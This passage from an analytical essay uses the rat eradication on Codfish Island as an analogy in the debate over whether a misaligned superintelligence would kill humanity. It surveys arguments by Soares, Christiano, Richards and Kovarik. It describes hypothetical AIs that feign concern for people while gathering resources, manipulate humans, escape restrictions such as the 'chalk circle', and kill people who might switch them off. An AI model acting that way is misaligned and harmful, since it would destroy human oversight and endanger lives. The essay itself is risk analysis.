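The obstacle case also differs in how thorough the killing must be. The Department could not stop at 99 per cent, because kiore can recover within a few years. People breed much more slowly, so if 1 per cent of humanity survived and grew by 2 per cent a year, the population would take more than 230 years to recover. An AI that killed people only to get them out of the way would therefore have less reason to find the last few, unless those few could build something dangerous.

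*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans as possibilities that people can work to avoid. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to reach people in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

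### Dependence and checkpoints

Four researchers in computer science, neuroscience and mathematics, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in *Noema* in 2023 that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity. They listed three ways one species drives another to extinction: competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its climate or habitat. They wrote that none of these applies to current AI.

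The Codfish Island campaign doesn't fit neatly into this list. Poisoning resembles hunting, but nobody wanted to eat or sell the rats. Richards and colleagues do consider deliberate mass killing under the heading of hunting, and they answer that an AI would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They say much less about the motive that mattered on Codfish Island, where people killed the rats because they were in the way, than about the means of killing.

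They also deny that intelligence decides which species survives. In the Late Devonian, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. So a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, though intelligence can still make destruction easier. Critics reply that the gaps in intelligence between most species have been too small to matter much, and that humans are the exception. Codfish Island supports the critics, since no other animal could have killed every rat there and left the forest standing.

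A better reason for doubt is that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and networks. Richards and colleagues compare this to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants. A superintelligence would presumably recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity. The Department never needed kiore, so the eradication is not evidence of how an agent would treat a species it depends on.

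This protection lasts only as long as AI depends on people. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chipmaking, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources. They thought this was a distant prospect, partly because robotics was developing far more slowly than AI. Robots have improved since then. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have tried out humanoid robots in their factories, and engineers now use language models to plan what robots do. But robots that do a few jobs in a factory built and maintained by people are still far from running a mine or a chip plant on their own.

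Richards and colleagues regard each major step towards full automation as a *checkpoint*, a point at which people could notice the danger and intervene. The Department trapped the kiore every month for three years, tested bait on their island and ran a practice drop, but no rat could work out what was coming, whereas people might. Suppose full automation takes ten steps, and people have a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each one (both figures are invented). If these chances are independent, the probability that people stop at some step is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

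The ten steps probably aren't independent. Critics point out that countries gain economic and military advantages by giving AI more control over their infrastructure, and the same competition could lead them to take all ten. A superintelligence might also pretend to care about people while it gathered resources or recruited human helpers. Richards and colleagues recognise that an AI could manipulate people, and recommend training the public to resist it, as companies already train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. This training would help against today's scams, but it is a much less convincing defence against an AI that understands people better than they understand themselves.

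They support some research on extinction but oppose making it a global priority, because attention and money are limited and AI already causes other harms. They compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They note that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so improbable. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very improbable, which their opponents dispute.

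Their approach also relies on people recognising a checkpoint when they reach it. On Big South Cape Island in 1964, eminent scientists preferred to watch the ship rats rather than act, and three native species died out. The experts there disagreed about the danger even after the rats had overrun the island, though one case is not enough to tell how often waiting goes wrong.

A stronger agent may also leave weaker ones alone. People ignore plankton, avoid jellyfish and look after bees because bees pollinate crops. Greater ability doesn't necessarily make killing more attractive, because it can also make avoidance and cooperation easier. With rats in New Zealand, however, greater ability did lead people to kill. When conservationists believed that rats were unbeatable, they mostly put up with them. Once they had a reliable method of eradication, they used it repeatedly. According to The Turnstone,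 people have now cleared more than 100 islands of rats and other invasive mammals.

### An AI that does not care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. His first reason for expecting it to kill them is that living things contain energy, which the AI would take if it were worth the effort of collecting. The sun holds far more energy, but the AI could use both. If it enclosed the sun to capture the light, the Earth would freeze, and everyone would die even if the AI had no interest in their bodies.

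His second reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this. The Department made a similar comparison. It could have guarded kākāpō nests from kiore every breeding season, but it expected a single eradication to make that unnecessary.

Soares says people haven't killed all the cows because they don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful to them than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those without an economic use survive because some people like them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but Soares believes making an AI care even a little is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

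Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects in a reply that Soares leaves out the quantities. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all of it would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which also suggests that the AI would gain little.

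The disagreement is easier to see as an inequality. An AI that weighs only these costs will spare people if

*v* > *r* + *m*,

where *v* is the value it places on their survival, *r* is what it gives up by leaving them the resources they need, and *m* is the cost of making sure they cannot threaten it, all as shares of the AI's total resources. Soares's indifferent AI has a *v* of zero, so it kills people if sparing them costs anything at all. Christiano thinks that *r* and *m* would be so tiny for a very powerful AI that even a trace of concern would settle the matter. A trace of dislike could settle it the other way. Humanity, he points out, would readily spend a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment or respecting gods that most people doubt exist.

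The Department was nowhere near that rich. Guarding the nests used staff and money that it needed elsewhere, so its *m* was large. This fits Christiano's view that a weak AI might kill a lot of people while trying to take control, because it could not otherwise be sure of controlling them. He thinks human extinction after an AI takeover would most likely come from a war between AI systems, in which one system seized resources from people to gain a few days on its rivals. Overall, he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

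The kiore also illustrate how slight concern for a species can fail to protect its individual members. Most local Māori wanted the species to survive, but they were satisfied with the population on Stewart Island, and every rat on Codfish Island died. An AI that cared slightly about humanity might keep a few people in one place and kill the rest. Soares has a related worry, that an AI which cared about something resembling humans would replace them with a version it liked better.

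Soares tells Christiano that he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, before a long fight over resources can develop. He stresses that the essay concerns only an utterly indifferent AI, and that the case for expecting one needs a separate argument. Another commenter replies that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so it matters whether such warnings are accurate. The commenter also thinks that providing several superintelligent guards for every human would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

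A further comment on the page gives a rough estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over. If it did, the comment gives a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about one in three. The commenter later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20 per cent. Soares is much more pessimistic about the future as a whole, and told The Spectator that someone born today is probably more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Codfish Island can't help to choose between these predictions, because it is a single case in which the stronger side decided to kill and can't show how often that happens.

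### The last survivors

In a 2025 Scientific American article, Michael Vermeer of the American think tank RAND described how his team set out to test whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

Rat eradication gives this hypothesis some support. The ecologist James Russell once tried to catch a rat called Razza, and a paper in *Nature* described its escape. He told Scientific American that this showed how hard it is to catch the first rat to reach an island, or the last one on it. Codfish Island is small, but the Department still needed years to prepare. The Earth's land area is about ten million times the island's. The NZ Herald reported that a study led by Zachary Carter found that, even in New Zealand, only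 14 of 74 islands were likely to be free of rats by 2050 without a technical breakthrough.

The formula for killing every rat also gives an idea of how hard it would be to kill every person. If each of eight billion people independently had a chance *p* of surviving an attack, a 95 per cent chance of killing them all would require *p* to be no more than about 6 in a trillion, which is far lower than any known weapon could achieve.

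The calculation assumes a single attack, though. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could take its time, because people would probably never regain control. It could force some people to kill others, or trick a small group into building weapons. If each round of killing missed a random 1 per cent of those still alive, six rounds would leave fewer than 0.01 survivors on average. But real survivors, like the last three weka on Codfish Island, would be those best at escaping the methods already used, so later rounds would work less well unless the AI changed its methods.

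The Department also had advantages that an AI might lack. Its bait, fuel and helicopters came from elsewhere, and its staff could go home. An AI that attacked people everywhere would destroy the workforce that supplied it, unless it had already replaced those workers. The Department learned its method on other islands over almost 40 years. When it failed on Coppermine Island, the rats on Codfish Island learned nothing. If an AI tried to exterminate the people of one country and failed, everyone else would know. It could rehearse in simulations, but these might not prepare it for how people would respond.

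Many forecasters doubt that an AI would bother with the most isolated people. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* discusses a forecasting tournament that counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants argued that remote communities could survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might ignore them because they posed no threat. Even growing by 2 per cent a year, a population of 5,000 would need about 700 years to reach eight billion.

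AISafety.info accepts that an AI might not target these people but argues that they would die anyway, as a side effect. An AI in uncontested control of the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. It might cover the Earth with factories and power plants, scorch it with waste heat or block out the sun. Nuclear explosions have a limited range and immunity limits pandemics, but this kind of growth would not naturally stop while people still had room to live.

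The argument for complete extinction relies more on incidental killing, like that of the fernbirds, than on deliberate killing, like that of the kiore. The fernbirds recovered because the bait rotted and the Department didn't drop any more. If it had kept baiting the island for decades, there would probably be no fernbirds there now.

Christiano agrees that an AI developing its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he considers this far more plausible than the AI enclosing the sun. But he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month, which is negligible for something that plans to use whole galaxies. AISafety.info allows that people might survive if the AI cared about them a little or made some kind of deal. Both sides accept that a small amount of concern could be enough, and they disagree mainly about whether an AI with the wrong goals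 would have any.

### Rats and people

The rats could not understand what was happening to them, because nothing in their experience could have connected the noise of a helicopter with their deaths a week later. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, suggests that people might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence was doing. He imagines that ants have somehow arranged for humans to serve them. In one scenario, these humans enjoy killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten some ants. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

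People understand poison, weapons and factories, so they would recognise many threats that kiore could not. Conitzer argues that the most dangerous plan might use ideas people don't have. This worry is reasonable but hard to weigh, because by definition nobody can give an example of such a plan.

The rats also could not bargain, because no kiore could promise to leave eggs alone and the Department could not have offered it anything in return. People can make promises and threats, and might have work or knowledge to trade. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner. That may be true eventually, but an AI that still needed human labour would have a reason to keep its side of a bargain. Local Māori who wanted kiore to survive elsewhere did speak for the species, but nobody outside humanity is known to be in a position to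 do the same for people.

The rats also could not organise, whereas people can warn each other, destroy equipment and fight back. This makes people harder to kill, but gives an AI more reason to see them as obstacles. The kiore were a nuisance because of what they ate, but a person who might switch off the AI or build a rival is a much greater threat to its plans.

The largest difference is that people build AI systems, whereas kiore had no part in creating the Department of Conservation or choosing its goals. Conitzer notes the same flaw in his own comparison, since ants and humans both evolved while AI is a human creation. He thinks it doesn't matter for imagining what success would look like, which is his only purpose. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether an AI would attack people, because developers can test a system, retrain it or decide not to build it. Training has reduced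 harmful behaviour in some experiments, though it has also taught some models to cheat.

The Department also destroyed only one population of kiore, not the species, which lived on many other islands. It could rely on this fact when it sought support. If people had known that these were the last kiore in the world, the decision would have been much harder, and some of the eradication's supporters would probably have opposed it. The nearest human equivalent is the destruction of one community, which would be terrible, but humanity would survive.

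Finally, neither side in such a conflict would necessarily act as one agent. The Department had to work with its scientists, pilots, suppliers and budget holders, and with Ngāi Tahu, and any of them could have delayed or changed the plan. Many copies of the same AI might agree with each other more easily than people in an organisation do, which would make such delays and changes less likely. But different AI systems might also compete, and Christiano thinks competition would make them more dangerous to bystanders. Humanity is also divided, and Soares expects that some people would gladly give an AI the tools to kill everyone, whereas the kiore did nothing to help the Department.

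### What a model has to include

These many differences raise the question of whether a rat eradication can inform arguments about AI at all. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) offer a way to decide. *Extinction Risks from AI* examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an agent pursues it to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a simplified model would need in order to test the usual argument for it.

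That argument has four steps. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, extreme disruption kills people, because they depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough.

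To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine drawing a chalk circle around a dangerous robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to follow its instructions, build a second robot from its own parts, or rub out the chalk. It might also find an unforeseen way to manipulate people into withdrawing the order.

A model can be inaccurate and still be useful, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on. For example, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, however well it describes the rocket. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step of the extinction argument and add two general conditions. The table applies them to Codfish Island, with the Department as the agent and the rats in place of humanity.

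| Condition | Codfish Island in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Someone designed or chose the model mainly to represent the subject accurately | No. The Department was removing rats, not modelling AI |
| The things people care about have no simple definition | Yes. "No rats" is simple, but "a restored island" is not |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Hardly. The Department had bait, aircraft and a limited budget |
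| Humanity can die out | Only if the loss of one rat population counts as extinction |
| The agent has ways round its restrictions | Partly. The bait had effects that nobody foresaw, but the Department did not try to escape its limits |
| Experts can find the best strategies and prove that they are the best | No |

The failure to meet the first condition is serious. Kovarik and colleagues remark that the rules of chess model the game well but model a war between two medieval kingdoms poorly, even though the pieces include kings and knights. A rat eradication might resemble human extinction in the same superficial way. The last condition matters less, because a model that fails it can still provide evidence, but not a rigorous proof.

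The Codfish Island case also lacks an extremely powerful agent pursuing a faulty goal without limit, which the argument mainly depends on. The Department had modest powers, accepted delays to protect other animals and stopped when it was satisfied that the rats were gone. The case therefore can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, which does not cover agents that stop.

It is hard to think of a better model. Kovarik and colleagues expect that anything meeting all of their conditions would be too complicated to analyse rigorously, while a realistic experiment might require building the kind of AI people worry about. They suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if there is one. They also acknowledge that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model.

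Codfish Island may be useful for one of those parts. In the third step of their argument, Kovarik and colleagues add that people would probably resist the disruption, and that an AI might kill them to prevent this, just as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than keeping one in prison. The Department faced this kind of choice with kiore and chose to kill them once rather than control them forever. Whether an AI would reach the same conclusion about people depends on how much it would have to give up to live with them, and Soares and Christiano differ enormously about that.
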